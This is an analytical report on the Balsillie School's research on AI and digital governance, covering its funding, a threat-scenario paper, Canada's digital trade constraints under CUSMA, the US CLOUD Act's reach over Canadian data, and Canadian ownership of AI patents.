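# The Balsillie School's research on AI and digital governance

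## The Balsillie School and its technology research

The Balsillie School of International Affairs (BSIA) is a graduate school and research institute in Waterloo, Ontario, that works on global governance and international public policy. Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry phone, founded it in 2007. Its four research centres and networks study migration, food and cities. Technology became a priority later, and since 2023 a $5 million gift has paid for work on artificial intelligence (AI), data, online platforms and digital trade. Much of that work concerns who controls Canada's data and who owns the AI that Canadian researchers invent. It also bears on multilateral AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and forums on AI that many states share, because Canada's freedom to act at home affects what it can offer abroad.

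### What belongs to the school and what to CIGI

Three institutions run the school as equal partners: the University of Waterloo, Wilfrid Laurier University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a separate Waterloo think tank that Balsillie also founded. According to the school's *Annual Report 2023-24*, the universities employ the faculty and offer the academic programmes, while CIGI contributes in-house expertise and a network of practitioners to outreach and joint research. In August 2024, the board had six members, two from each partner.

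The school confers no degrees of its own, according to the University of Waterloo's *Balsillie School receives $5 million for responsible technology*. Waterloo and Laurier each grant its students doctorates in global governance. Waterloo also grants a master's in global governance, and Laurier grants one in international public policy. By 2026 the school had added a master's in development practice and had about 100 graduate students.

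The school and CIGI are easy to confuse because they share a founder, a building and some staff. Wesley Wark, who writes on intelligence and foreign interference, is a fellow of both. The publisher is the safest guide to whose work is whose. The school publishes the Balsillie Papers, the Balsillie Case Studies and the Balsillie Survey. CIGI issues its own papers and conference reports, among them *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report that urges governments to prepare for the possibility of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence within five years. That is a much bolder claim about AI than most of the school's publications make. The two are also funded differently. CIGI has had money from the governments of Canada and Ontario as well as from Balsillie, as Hilt acknowledges in *Waterloo Technology Foresight Event*. The school's technology programme depends largely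 on the one family gift.

### The clusters and the Technology Governance Initiative

The school groups its researchers in six clusters: Conflict and Security; Environment and Resources; Global Institutions, Diplomacy and Justice; Global Political Economy; Migration, Mobilities and Social Politics; and STEM for Global Resilience. Only the last is explicitly about technology, and it covers energy and climate as well as AI. Four of its twelve events in 2023-24 were about AI or data, including a talk on AI ethics and the launch of a book on information and global power. Others dealt with hydrogen, net-zero targets and the health workforce. The members listed under *STEM for Global Resilience* include Lee Tiedrich, a lawyer who serves on AI expert groups of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and Mark Humphries, a historian who also programs.

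The Technology Governance Initiative cuts across these clusters. The Balsillie School's plan for it, *BSIA Technology Governance Initiative*, describes a "window of opportunity" to make the school a global leader by combining international affairs with Waterloo's strength in technology. The plan proposes five yearly donations, rising from $800,000 in September 2023 to $1.1 million in September 2027, which add up to the $5 million. More than half of the planned spending, $2.7 million, would go to visiting scholars. An annual survey would cost about $940,000 and case studies about $390,000, with most of the rest going to a summer school, paid internships and a student symposium. The plan includes no donations after 2027, so the initiative will need new money to continue past its fifth year.

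Relying on a single donor raises questions about independence, especially because Balsillie chairs the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group that has hosted interns from the initiative. Under the plan, a committee from all the partner institutions selects the scholars, and Balsillie has no stated role in the selection. At the launch, he called good governance and effective policy "critical for national resilience" and looked to researchers in Waterloo for solutions. He did not say how governments should regulate AI, whether he thinks it threatens human survival, or what intellectual property rules he favours. In February 2024 he appeared at the school with Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard scholar known for the idea of surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit from tracking what people do. None of this is evidence that he shapes what the school's authors conclude.

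### Balsillie Scholars

The school hosts visiting researchers and practitioners, called Balsillie Scholars, to work on technology governance. The University of Waterloo announced stays of three months to a year, but Momin (2024), in *Addressing rapid technological change*, gave a range of six weeks to six months. The Balsillie School's *Balsillie Scholars* directory lists 19 people with stays between June 2024 and January 2027. Half of these stays last five months or less.

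| Length of stay | Scholars | Examples of their subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three months | 9 | Data and AI governance (Susan Ariel Aaronson); undersea cables (Brendon Cannon); nuclear waste and climate pollutants (Barry Rabe) |
| Five or six months | 4 | AI and access to government information (Matt Malone); a wargame on geoengineering (Elizabeth Chalecki) |
| Seven or eight months | 2 | Chatbots in government (Ana Brandusescu); machine learning for safety-critical uses (Abbas Yazdinejad) |
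| A year or more | 4 | Digital trade law (Barry Appleton); green hydrogen (Münür Sacit Herdem) |

The descriptions of six of the 19 mention AI. The label "technology governance" evidently covers people who would not normally read one another's work. Someone who comes for ten weeks probably also arrives with a research agenda formed elsewhere. It is therefore risky to speak of a Balsillie School position on AI. Longer stays do seem to lead to more output, though. Appleton, a trade lawyer who came for a year, has written several of the school's papers on digital trade.

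### What the school publishes

The *Balsillie Papers*, a Balsillie School journal that began in spring 2020, publishes work for policymakers as much as for academics. Submissions must be 2,500 to 3,500 words long and undergo double-blind peer review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names. That length is enough for an argument and a recommendation but leaves little room for a full account of data or method. The school also issues longer special reports under the same name.

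The Balsillie Case Studies are peer-reviewed teaching materials that each pair a true account of a governance dilemma with a note of questions for the classroom. The series had reached number 25 by 2026, and its subjects include Estonia's system for exchanging government data and South Korea's use of personal data to trace COVID-19 contacts. The planners budgeted $5,250 for each study, which is enough to document a decision well but hardly enough to test a general claim. Of that, $1,500 went to the lead author and up to $1,000 to travel for fieldwork.

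The Balsillie School published its first annual survey, *Balsillie Survey 2025*, in May 2026, on technology sovereignty. The term is close to digital sovereignty, a state's practical ability to make and enforce its own rules on data, algorithms and computing infrastructure. The school's *Canada requires unified strategy and protection for its technology* summarized the answers as common frustration with federal policy on procurement, funding, keeping talent and bringing inventions to market. Respondents also complained of "regulatory fog" and of research spending that does not produce economic results.

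The Balsillie School recruited respondents for its *Balsillie Survey* through an open invitation, which asked technology leaders to take part if they wanted to "influence the national technology agenda". People who answer such a call are likely to have grievances and a stake in the remedy, so the results are better evidence of what engaged firms want than of what the whole industry thinks. The next round, *Balsillie Survey 2026*, covers the governance of AI, data, quantum computing, cybersecurity, intellectual property and standards, and is open to policymakers and researchers as well as industry.

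The Legal Advisory Centre is more like a law practice than a journal. The Balsillie School says the Centre's mission is to equip "Canada and its partners" to safeguard their sovereignty, and the Centre's first priority is the 2026 review of the North American trade agreement. Its members write as advocates for a client, which is legitimate as long as readers know it.

Permanent faculty have contributed relatively little to this research. The annual report for 2023-24 lists more than a hundred faculty publications, of which three have AI in the title: an article on AI in education and peer review, a commentary on disinformation and AI-driven threats, and a newspaper piece calling for a "rights-based" approach to AI worldwide. Ann Fitz-Gerald, the school's director, or Jatin Nathwani, the engineer who leads the STEM cluster, wrote or co-wrote each of them. A few colleagues work on related subjects.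 Eric Helleiner co-wrote an article on central bank digital currencies and monetary sovereignty, and Shelly Ghai Bajaj, a postdoctoral fellow, wrote with Bessma Momani on disinformation in Canadian elections. Fitz-Gerald and Nathwani produced most of the in-house writing on AI that year, and visiting scholars have since joined them.

### The 2021 workshop

The school was interested in AI before it received the gift. On 14 January 2021 it held a four-hour online workshop with CIGI and the Global Arena Research Institute. About 20 scholars, officials and industry figures took part, from organisations including the European Defence Agency, the UK Cabinet Office and Volkswagen. The organisers wanted to discuss the policy and ethical problems of AI and to start a research programme that would combine the technical and social sciences.

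The most useful part of the Balsillie School's workshop report, *AI, Global Governance and International Public Policy*, covers what participants called digital multilateralism. They saw no truly global forum for AI. They doubted that the United Nations had enough staff with the right mix of skills, and they expected the United States and China to prefer their own rules. They pointed to the Financial Stability Board as a model, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks across borders. CIGI had already proposed a similar Digital Stability Board to coordinate standards and advise on regulation. Others suggested starting with easier matters where states' interests overlap, such as taxation or policing the dark web.

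The ten recommendations are weaker than the discussion behind them. In several, the participants called for more interdisciplinary law, teaching and debate. In others, they asked governments to study the costs and benefits of AI with the private sector, support civil society as a watchdog and take particular care over autonomous weapons. One recommendation is that national AI frameworks should be consistent with universal instruments such as human rights declarations. Another is that technology firms and multilateral bodies should adjust to each country's ethical needs, which will differ. Both may be right, but they conflict when a government claims that its own values permit, say, mass surveillance, and the participants offered no way to settle such a case beyond continued dialogue. They also did not assign most of the tasks to any particular institution.

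### Scenarios for AI threats

In October 2023 Fitz-Gerald tried a more structured method in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threat Vectors*, written with Dmytro Chumachenko and Halyna Padalko, two Ukrainian AI researchers, and Vijay Ganesh, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. They began by reviewing research on deepfakes and text generators, and from it identified three kinds of threat: fake identities, such as an invented expert; fake information, such as propaganda that nobody can trace; and fake behaviour, such as bots that simulate public support.

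They then applied Field Anomaly Relaxation, a planning technique that lays out a problem in columns. Each column lists one factor's possible states in order of severity, and a scenario links states across the columns. The columns here were the three kinds of threat. In one scenario, a deepfake discredits a leader, untraceable disinformation supplies false evidence, and a targeted attack on the leader's institutions follows. The closest real case was the 2022 hack of a Ukrainian news broadcast, in which a fake Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukrainians to surrender. In another scenario, an invented opinion leader gains a following with the help of AI-generated profiles.

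Fitz-Gerald and colleagues inferred three national trends from these samples: governments unable to anticipate such threats, more local conflict, and lost economic opportunity. They urged states to treat data as an instrument of national power and to consider new institutions for data.

The paper's classification of threats is sensible, but its forecasts are much less well supported. It lists three threats under each of three headings, which gives 27 possible combinations of one from each. It illustrates four of these and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Two of its real-world examples, a bank data breach reported in 2019 and fake Twitter accounts from 2020, do not show AI being used. It also presents unrest in Paris and Sweden and rising crime in Toronto as outcomes of the trend without tracing any of it to AI. The paper describes its analysis as preliminary and recommends further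 research. It is best read as a record of what worried policy researchers in the first year of ChatGPT.

### The partnership with RUSI

The school's security work has since moved towards law and export controls. The Balsillie School's *BSIA announces new partnership to explore the impact of disruptive technologies* describes a two-year arrangement with CIGI and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, for joint research, policy briefs and seminars in 2025 and 2026. Rachel Ellehuus, RUSI's director general, explained the choice of partners by saying that Britain and Canada are vulnerable as the United States and China pull away from the rest of the world in advanced technology.

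A fuller research programme is to run from July 2026 to June 2028, with a postdoctoral researcher paid by Mitacs, a Canadian research funding body. According to the Balsillie School's *Post-Doctoral Scholar Position*, governments designed today's multilateral export controls for physical goods and nuclear materials, which customs officers can stop at a border. These controls miss AI with both civilian and military uses, because it can cross as a file or as know-how. The partners want to find out how well Canada and Britain govern such technologies now and to propose something better. Their four themes are AI, the role of private industry, national strategies and standards, and opportunities for collaboration with China. The China theme fits awkwardly in a programme about threats to national security, and it raises the question of whether new controls should bind only allies or also the rivals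 whose technology worries them.

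## Digital trade rules and control of Canadian data

Barry Appleton, interim director of the school's Legal Advisory Centre, fears that Canada will sign commercial treaties that give up its power to regulate AI and data before it has decided how to use that power. The Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which took effect in July 2020, already limits that power in Chapter 19, its chapter on digital trade.

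### How a trade agreement limits data and AI law

In a trade agreement, each government promises the others not to adopt certain measures. If it breaks the promise, another party can take the dispute to a panel and, if it wins, withdraw trade benefits of similar value. The agreement does not strike down the domestic law itself. It often affects legislation before any dispute, when officials drop or narrow a bill because they expect a challenge. Three articles of Chapter 19 matter most for AI and data.

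| Article | What a government may not do | Exception within the article |
|---|---|---|
| 19.11, data transfers | Stop or restrict a business from sending information across the border, including personal information | Measures necessary for a legitimate public policy goal, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily and restrict transfers no more than necessary |
| 19.12, computing facilities | Make a business use or locate computing facilities in the country as a condition of operating there | None |
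| 19.16, source code | Demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using software | A regulator or court may demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or proceeding |

The source code article affects AI most directly. A Canadian regulator could demand the code of a hiring system it suspected of discrimination. Canada would find it much harder to defend a law requiring every foreign developer to hand over code before selling an AI product. Negotiators settled the text in 2018, and it is unclear whether the article covers a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

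Other parts of the agreement give governments more freedom to act. Chapter 19 does not apply to government procurement, or to information that a government holds or that a contractor processes for it. Article 32.1 adds exceptions for measures necessary to protect health or to enforce privacy laws. Article 32.2 allows a government to do what it considers necessary for its essential security.

If Canada required all health data on Canadians to stay on servers in the country, the rule would probably be allowed for a health ministry's own records, even if a private company stored them. It would be harder to defend for a US company that sells a therapy app directly to patients. Forcing the company to use Canadian servers would conflict with Article 19.12, and forbidding it to send records to the United States would need a justification under Article 19.11.

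Canada would then rely on the health and privacy exceptions, and the outcome would depend on whether the rule was necessary. US lawyers would argue that encryption, with the keys kept in Canada, would protect patients just as well. They could also quote Appleton, who argues in his later work that storing data in Canada does not protect it from US legal demands. A law would be easier to defend if it let companies store records anywhere, as long as they could not read them without permission from the patient or a Canadian court.

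### The case for legislating first

In *Code Before Clause*, Appleton (2025) called on Ottawa to suspend exploratory talks with the European Union on a digital trade agreement. He published the paper two days before a federal consultation on the talks closed. The EU already had comprehensive laws on privacy, online platforms and AI, while Canada had no AI act and no online harms act. Appleton expected Canada to end up adopting European rules because it had none of its own to put forward.

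He also warned of "double lock-in", in which conflicting promises to the United States and the EU would paralyse Canadian lawmaking. He did not name a law that one treaty would require and the other forbid, and the two models overlap considerably. The EU's agreement with Singapore also bans forced transfers of source code and unjustified requirements to store data locally, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands*. The more likely danger is that a second treaty would repeat CUSMA's limits, so that Canada would still face them if it left CUSMA.

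Appleton's main evidence of Canadian weakness is that Canada abandoned its Digital Services Tax, a 3% levy on large platforms, under US pressure. He argued that if Canada could not defend a modest tax, it would struggle to defend audits of algorithms or rules on where data must be kept. In 2023, Canada exported C$15.2 billion of information and communication technology services and imported C$25.8 billion. Appleton took this deficit as a sign of dependence on foreign infrastructure.

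The tax is an awkward example for him, because it was already Canadian law when the government gave it up, so legislating first did not help. The pressure came from Canada's reliance on the US market, which a new statute on algorithms would not reduce. The trade figures also cover all partners, although the paper is about Europe. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) shows a more even balance for the broader category of digitally delivered services, with the EU selling Canada €11.2 billion in 2025 and buying €8.6 billion.

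Appleton also wrote that Google and Facebook extract more than C$30 billion a year from Canada, a figure with much weaker support. In his notes, he cites an industry estimate that the whole Canadian digital advertising market was worth C$18.1 billion in 2024, with about 80%, or some C$14.5 billion, going to those two companies. He reached the higher figure by adding advertising bought in the United States and aimed at Canadians, but he did not show how much of it there is. Both amounts are revenue, and he did not subtract the value of the advertising to the Canadian firms that buy it.

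Appleton proposed a programme in four phases, with binding trade commitments only after the first three:

- **Six months:** interim rules to keep data from critical public systems and regulated sectors in Canada, and a temporary AI oversight task force.
- **12 months:** three acts, on digital sovereignty, algorithmic accountability and the protection of digital infrastructure.
- **18 months:** a digital governance agency, a public corporation to offer an alternative to foreign platforms, and a standards commission.
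- **24 months:** non-binding cooperation agreements, work on international standards, and sovereignty protections in trade agreements.

He was right that laws achieve little without staff and budgets, but he did not estimate what his proposals would cost. The order of the proposals is also questionable. Canada would need the independent study of what CUSMA allows, which he recommended separately, before it adopted the interim rules, since Article 19.12 forbids the government from requiring many private firms to store data locally.

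If Ottawa negotiated anyway, Appleton wanted it to insist on reciprocity and equivalency. The EU would accept Canadian rules, including the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as equal to its own, and Canada would keep the right to revise them as technology changed. But the directive governs how federal departments use automated systems, while the EU's AI Act also binds private companies, so European negotiators would have had little reason to treat the two as equivalent.

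### What waiting would have cost

According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026), Canada and the EU launched negotiations on 5 March 2026 and announced their conclusion on 30 October. MLex's *EU, Canada make progress on cross-border data flows, privacy* (2026) reported substantial progress on data flows and privacy by the end of July. The agreement is not yet in force. EU lawyers must check and translate the text before it goes to the Council and the European Parliament.

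In *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement* (2026), University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist expects the unpublished text to follow Europe's template, because this is the EU's third such agreement. He notes that Canada began consulting on its own model agreement in 2022 but never published one. This supports Appleton's complaint that Canada came unprepared, but it weakens his case for a pause, because more than three years without a model had left Canada no better prepared. A further pause would have helped only if ministers had used it to legislate.

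Taking part also gave Canadians a chance to ask for particular terms, rather than only accept or reject Europe's text. CIPS (2025), a policy centre at the University of Ottawa, recommended banning forced disclosure of source code, except for legitimate public interest purposes, and creating a joint body to resolve digital trade barriers. ITIF's *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) called for free data flows with only narrow exceptions.

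How much Canada obtained will depend on the agreement's wording. Global Affairs Canada says the agreement preserves its ability to regulate in areas such as privacy, public-sector data, procurement, culture, cybersecurity, finance and national security, but these examples do not include AI. For readers who share Appleton's concern, the source code article is the first place to check whether a regulator can inspect an AI system before anything has gone wrong.

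### How US law reaches data stored in Canada

Even a well-drafted trade agreement would not determine which government can demand Canadian data. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Appleton, 2026) examines the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Under the act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. The act covers data on a Microsoft server in Ontario because Microsoft controls the server.

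The act can also apply to Canadian companies with enough business in the United States. BCE, Canada's largest telecommunications company, bought the US internet provider Ziply Fiber in August 2025, and Appleton considers it almost certainly within US jurisdiction. Shopify, the Ottawa e-commerce company, processed 57% of its 2024 sales volume in the United States. Appleton's case is weaker for Rogers, another telecommunications company, which he lists as having no US subsidiary, employees or direct customers. He relies on its New York share listing, US investors and dealings with US suppliers. US courts usually look for a link between a company's American activities and the case, and a share listing has little to do with a Canadian customer's emails.

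By the government's count, more than 80% of Canadian cloud services rely on foreign infrastructure, and the armed forces use a version of Microsoft 365 to collaborate. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's approval. Appleton concludes that the same is true for Canada. He shows that US authorities could use the act to take Canadian government data, but he does not cite a case in which they have.

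Osler, a Canadian law firm, stresses that providers can challenge a demand that would make them break another country's law. Appleton replies that US judges rarely let foreign law prevail. In the 1980s, US courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia US$1.825 million for not handing over records from its Caribbean branches, despite local secrecy laws. He also argues that Canadian courts protect records held by phone and internet companies more strongly than US courts do. That is broadly right. US police still generally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages, but no Canadian judge is involved.

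### What an executive agreement would change

US investigators who want evidence located in Canada can ask the Canadian government for it under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Canadian officials review the request, and a Canadian court issues an order where the law requires one. Since March 2022 the two governments have been negotiating an executive agreement under the CLOUD Act that would let each country's authorities seek data directly from the other's companies. According to National Magazine, this would be much faster for both countries. Khoo and Robertson (2025), in *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind*, warn that US police could demand data from almost any Canadian communications or cloud provider with some US ties.

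Appleton's best evidence comes from Britain, whose agreement took effect in October 2022. In two years British authorities sent 20,142 requests to US providers, nearly all to intercept communications and 37 for stored data. (A table in his summary mistakenly gives the total as an annual figure, which doubles the rate.) He infers that such an agreement turns exceptional access into routine surveillance.

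The numbers are weaker evidence of the danger he emphasises, American access to Canadian data. US authorities made only 63 requests to British providers in the same period, though they could already reach much British data through US companies. On this evidence, Canadian police and intelligence agencies would probably use a Canadian agreement most. That calls for strict domestic limits on those agencies, which is a different remedy from keeping the United States out.

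*Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* ends with seven recommendations. Appleton would suspend the negotiations until Canada has settled the constitutional questions and secured stronger safeguards than Britain or Australia obtained. He would amend the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act so that Canada could forbid companies from complying with foreign data demands, and he would move defence, security and pension systems to Canadian-controlled infrastructure. He also recommends tiered procurement rules, encryption with government-held keys, more staff for legal assistance requests, and disclosure by telecommunications companies of the foreign demands they receive.

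A Canadian blocking order and a suspension of the talks would work against each other. Appleton expects the order to strengthen a provider's challenge under a section of US law that protects only the laws of countries that have an executive agreement with the United States. By suspending the talks, Canada would leave providers with the weaker common-law argument that the Bank of Nova Scotia made unsuccessfully. Osler similarly says that an agreement provides additional grounds for challenging a warrant.

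Encryption is the strongest of the seven because even a court order cannot make a provider disclose data it cannot read. But it protects stored files better than files in use. A cloud AI service normally has to decrypt a document to summarise it, so a department that wants to use one must still consider who runs it.

In late November 2026, the federal government defined a sovereign provider for its AI Compute Access Fund as one that is incorporated in Canada, is ultimately Canadian-owned and controlled, and keeps its computing and data in the country. Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, finds that this definition falls short of the government's own standard on data sovereignty. The definition also falls short of Appleton's standard, which further requires Canadian control of encryption keys, audit powers and freedom from foreign legal demands. A Canadian-owned provider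 with a large US business could meet the federal definition and still receive a US order.

### European pressure on Canadian law

Europe can also influence Canadian law without a treaty. Matt Malone, a Balsillie Scholar, looks at the European Commission's "adequacy" decision, a finding that Canada protects personal data well enough for European companies to send it there freely. The Commission first made this finding in 2001 and renewed it in January 2024. The EU's highest court struck down similar arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020 because of US surveillance.

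Malone (2025), in a Balsillie Paper on data flows between Canada and the EU, argues that Bill C-8, a Canadian cybersecurity bill, could put the finding at risk. As introduced in June 2025, the bill would let a minister demand any information relevant to orders that secure the telecommunications system. Canada's signals intelligence agency could then reuse that information for foreign intelligence. Canadian law bars the agency from targeting people in Canada but not Europeans abroad, so European customers of Canadian companies would be especially exposed. Companies would often have to keep the directions they receive from the government secret, and in court they might never see the evidence against them.

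Malone shows convincingly that the bill has features that the European court objected to in US law. The Commission might not act on them, however. It renewed Canada's status while a very similar bill was before Parliament, and Malone acknowledges that it has treated Canada more gently than the United States. His remedy of stronger privacy safeguards makes sense either way. Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, supports the bill's aims and, IAPP reports, has also asked for limits on the new powers. If Parliament enacts them without such limits, the next test will be the Commission's review, due by early 2028.

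Geist thinks Canadians underrate this European influence. In *Elbows Up With Europe Too* (2026), he argues that turning from the US to the EU will replace one source of pressure with another, because the EU has exported its regulatory standards for decades. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (2026), he restates the conditions of closer cloud ties with the EU as if they were American demands. Canada would have to keep its cloud market open, limit "Buy Canadian" purchasing and follow a foreign privacy standard. If Canada fell below that standard, the other side could revoke the deal.

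Appleton's 2025 paper contains much the same warning about Europe, but his later work treats US jurisdiction as the main danger. Geist's comparison is a useful check on that emphasis. However, European rules mostly pressure Canada to protect personal data more strictly, whereas the CLOUD Act lets a foreign government obtain that data, so a Canadian could reasonably object to both but consider the CLOUD Act worse.

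### The CUSMA review and the Legal Advisory Centre

On 1 July 2026 the three CUSMA governments had to decide whether to extend the agreement to 2042. The United States declined, which triggered a series of annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). Without an extension, the agreement lasts until 2036, and its digital rules still bind Canada in the meantime.

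Talks between Canada and the United States then collapsed. By early November, the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney met President Donald Trump for just under 20 minutes on 18 November. In *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, Percival (2026) quotes Carney describing the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back".

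Digital policy is part of the dispute. Washington has objected to the Digital Services Tax and to the payments Canada requires from streaming services. In *The Same Instrument* (2026), Appleton reports that US trade officials also list Canada's sovereign cloud initiative as a trade barrier. They have drafted actions against digital services taxes under Section 301, a US law that authorises penalties for foreign practices Washington considers unreasonable.

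The Legal Advisory Centre has tried to give Canada something to bargain with. In March 2026, Appleton, Ann Fitz-Gerald and James Hinton, a fellow of the school, argued in a submission to the US Trade Representative that a proposed critical minerals agreement among allies should cover security, data governance, durable institutions and clean energy as well as mining. In a working paper the next month, Appleton proposed that US customs officers presume Canadian minerals to be free of forced labour, in return for matching Canadian checks on supply chains. He hopes that Canada's value as a supplier will help it hold firm on digital policy. For that, Ottawa would have to make the supply of minerals conditional on digital terms, at some risk to Canada's mining industry.

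Appleton has also changed his emphasis on how tightly CUSMA binds Canada. In 2025 he wrote of a "constraint crisis", but in a March 2026 working paper, *The Exits Exist*, he identified five levels of legal exit within the agreement, including the essential security exception. His CLOUD Act report also says that the exceptions leave room for sovereignty rules in procurement. It refers readers to its recommendations for the details, but those don't analyze CUSMA.

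The later view is closer to the treaty text, at least for government data and procurement. Private companies' data remain the difficult case, as the health example shows. Even if Canada won before a panel on its sovereign cloud, a partner willing to impose tariffs outside the dispute process could still pressure it to abandon the cloud, just as Canada faced pressure to drop its Digital Services Tax.

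## Patents, public money and the ownership of AI

Keeping Canadian data under Canadian law would not determine who profits from the AI that Canadians invent, often with public funding. Two Balsillie Papers from late 2025 address that question. James Hinton and Fabrice Blais-Savoie count patents and want Canadians to own more AI. Ana Brandusescu traces public money to private companies and wants governments to limit how AI is used.

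### How the patent study works

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. It names the inventors and the owner, called the assignee, which is generally a company. In *Canada's Deteriorating AI Position*, Hinton and Blais-Savoie (2025) compare inventors and assignees by country. If an engineer in Toronto invents something for Google, they count the invention as Canadian and the ownership as American.

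They searched Orbit Intelligence, a commercial database of patents from offices around the world, for AI patents with application dates from January 2005 to December 2023. Their search terms combined two existing lists, one from the World Intellectual Property Organization and one from Stanford University's AI Index. They found about 5.8 million applications and 2.7 million granted patents.

The database treats Google Canada as a Canadian company, so the authors reassigned any subsidiaries among each country's 100 largest patent owners to the parent company's country. Those 100 hold only about half of the patents, so smaller foreign-owned subsidiaries can still count as Canadian. The correction removed about 5% of Canada's patents in 2013 and 19% in 2023, which suggests that foreign companies' Canadian branches have become more important.

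The search is very broad, picking up any patent that mentions a term such as "machine learning" or "logistic regression" anywhere in its description, even in passing. In its results, the largest patent owner with Canadian ties is Schlumberger, an oilfield services company. A report for Intellectual Property Ontario, a provincial agency, used a different search and found around 438,000 AI patents worldwide. *Analysis from a Canadian Perspective*, from the federal industry department (ISED), counted only about 1,400 AI inventions by Canadian researchers between 1998 and 2017. The totals therefore mean little on their own. Comparisons between countries are safer, because the same search covered all of them.

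### Canada's rank and trend

The table gives the study's totals for patents still in force. The last column shows those totals divided by approximate 2023 populations, a calculation not in the study.

| Jurisdiction | Patents owned | Patents invented | Owned as a share of invented | Owned per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,071,011 | Not available | Not available | 760 |
| United States | 313,071 | 302,398 | 104% | 930 |
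| Japan | 147,128 | 140,185 | 105% | 1,180 |
| South Korea | 139,073 | 83,193 | 167% | 2,690 |
| European Union | 101,241 | 114,782 | 88% | 230 |
| United Kingdom | 14,024 | 22,751 | 62% | 210 |
| Canada | 12,598 | 21,120 | 60% | 310 |

Canada comes last of the seven in patents owned, with 0.7% of their total, but it owns more per person than the EU or Britain. Hinton made Canada's share sound smaller when he told a parliamentary committee that Canada owns about 12,000 of more than 2.7 million AI patents, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Science and Research in the 45th Parliament*. The first number covers patents in force, while the second appears to include lapsed patents.

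The 60% is a net ratio, not the share of Canadian inventions that Canadians own, because it also counts Canadian companies' patents on inventions made abroad. If every invention came from a single country, owners outside Canada would hold at least 40% of Canadian inventions, and probably more. But inventors often work across borders, and the paper does not explain how it counts joint inventions. Older federal data also suggest that foreign owners hold many Canadian inventions. ISED found that only 51% of Canadian AI researchers with patents had ties to a Canadian institution or to a multinational's Canadian subsidiary.

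Despite the study's title, Canada's AI inventions grew by about 40% between 2018 and 2023 and its ownership by about 20%, so the gap between invention and ownership widened. Hinton and Blais-Savoie expect Canada to be among the top three for inventions per person by the late 2020s. They also suggest that the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy of 2017 may have encouraged invention, because the increase began that year. But they date patents by first publication, which normally comes 18 months after filing, so most of the patents published in 2017 were for inventions older than the strategy.

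### Where companies file and who owns the invention

Appleton's figure that non-residents file about 88% of patent applications in Canada measures who seeks protection in the Canadian market, not where the inventions were made. A patent protects an invention only in the country that grants it, so when Samsung applies in Canada, it is usually protecting its Canadian sales of something its engineers invented elsewhere. Many foreign applicants apply through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor start with one international application, as Allard School of Law's *Do Foreign Inventors Get a Fair Shot at Patent Grant in Canada?* (2025) explains.

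Canadians also file abroad. Of the roughly 210 AI inventions by Canadian researchers that ISED counted for 2017, 138 were filed at the US patent office and 25 at Canada's. Even if Canadians kept ownership of all their inventions, foreigners could still file most of the patent applications in Canada, because Canada is a small part of the world market.

### South Korea as a model

Korean companies own far more AI patents than Korean inventors produce. Hinton and Blais-Savoie write that Korea once lost about 40% of its AI inventions to foreign owners, and they attribute 80% of the later growth in its holdings to inventions from abroad. Balsillie also admires the Korean approach and notes in *Jim Balsillie IAC National Summit Presentation 2025* that the government has made its intellectual property office a full ministry.

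The paper contrasts Canada's strategy with Korea's. Canada has channelled its money through three institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The federal government has spent between C$15 million and C$28 million a year since 2021 without clear public rules on who should receive the money. Google sponsors Vector, and Samsung has a laboratory at Mila. The institutes do not publish separate figures for public and private funding, and the authors' access to information request for those figures failed. Korea gives domestic start-ups priority for funding, implicitly discourages foreign takeovers and brings government, universities and companies together in incubators.

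These start-up policies probably explain little of Korea's lead. The paper points to very large companies as a likely cause, and Samsung alone had 1.7% of all AI patents published in 2022, half as many as the EU. Samsung was a global manufacturer decades before Korea adopted its AI strategy in 2019. Korea also patents heavily in other fields. According to ISED, AI made up a smaller share of Korean researchers' patents than of the world's from 2008 to 2017, while Canada's share was above average. To match Korea, Canada would need a company like Samsung, which a grant programme can't easily create.

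Local ownership does not guarantee control either. The Korean conglomerate HD Hyundai partly owns the Korean arm of Palantir, a US defence and data analytics company. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Canada–South Korea Technology Security* notes that Korea still depends on Palantir because the model design and core platform remain under foreign control.

### What patent counts miss

An inventor has to disclose an invention to patent it, so a company may prefer to keep its data, code and training methods secret. Hinton and Blais-Savoie accept that most corporate knowledge stays hidden this way, but they treat patents as a good guide to the rest. AI companies also have other reasons not to file. *Patenting AI*, by the Canadian law firm Smart & Biggar, mentions cost, the rush to market, patent offices' suspicion of software, and inventors' belief in open source.

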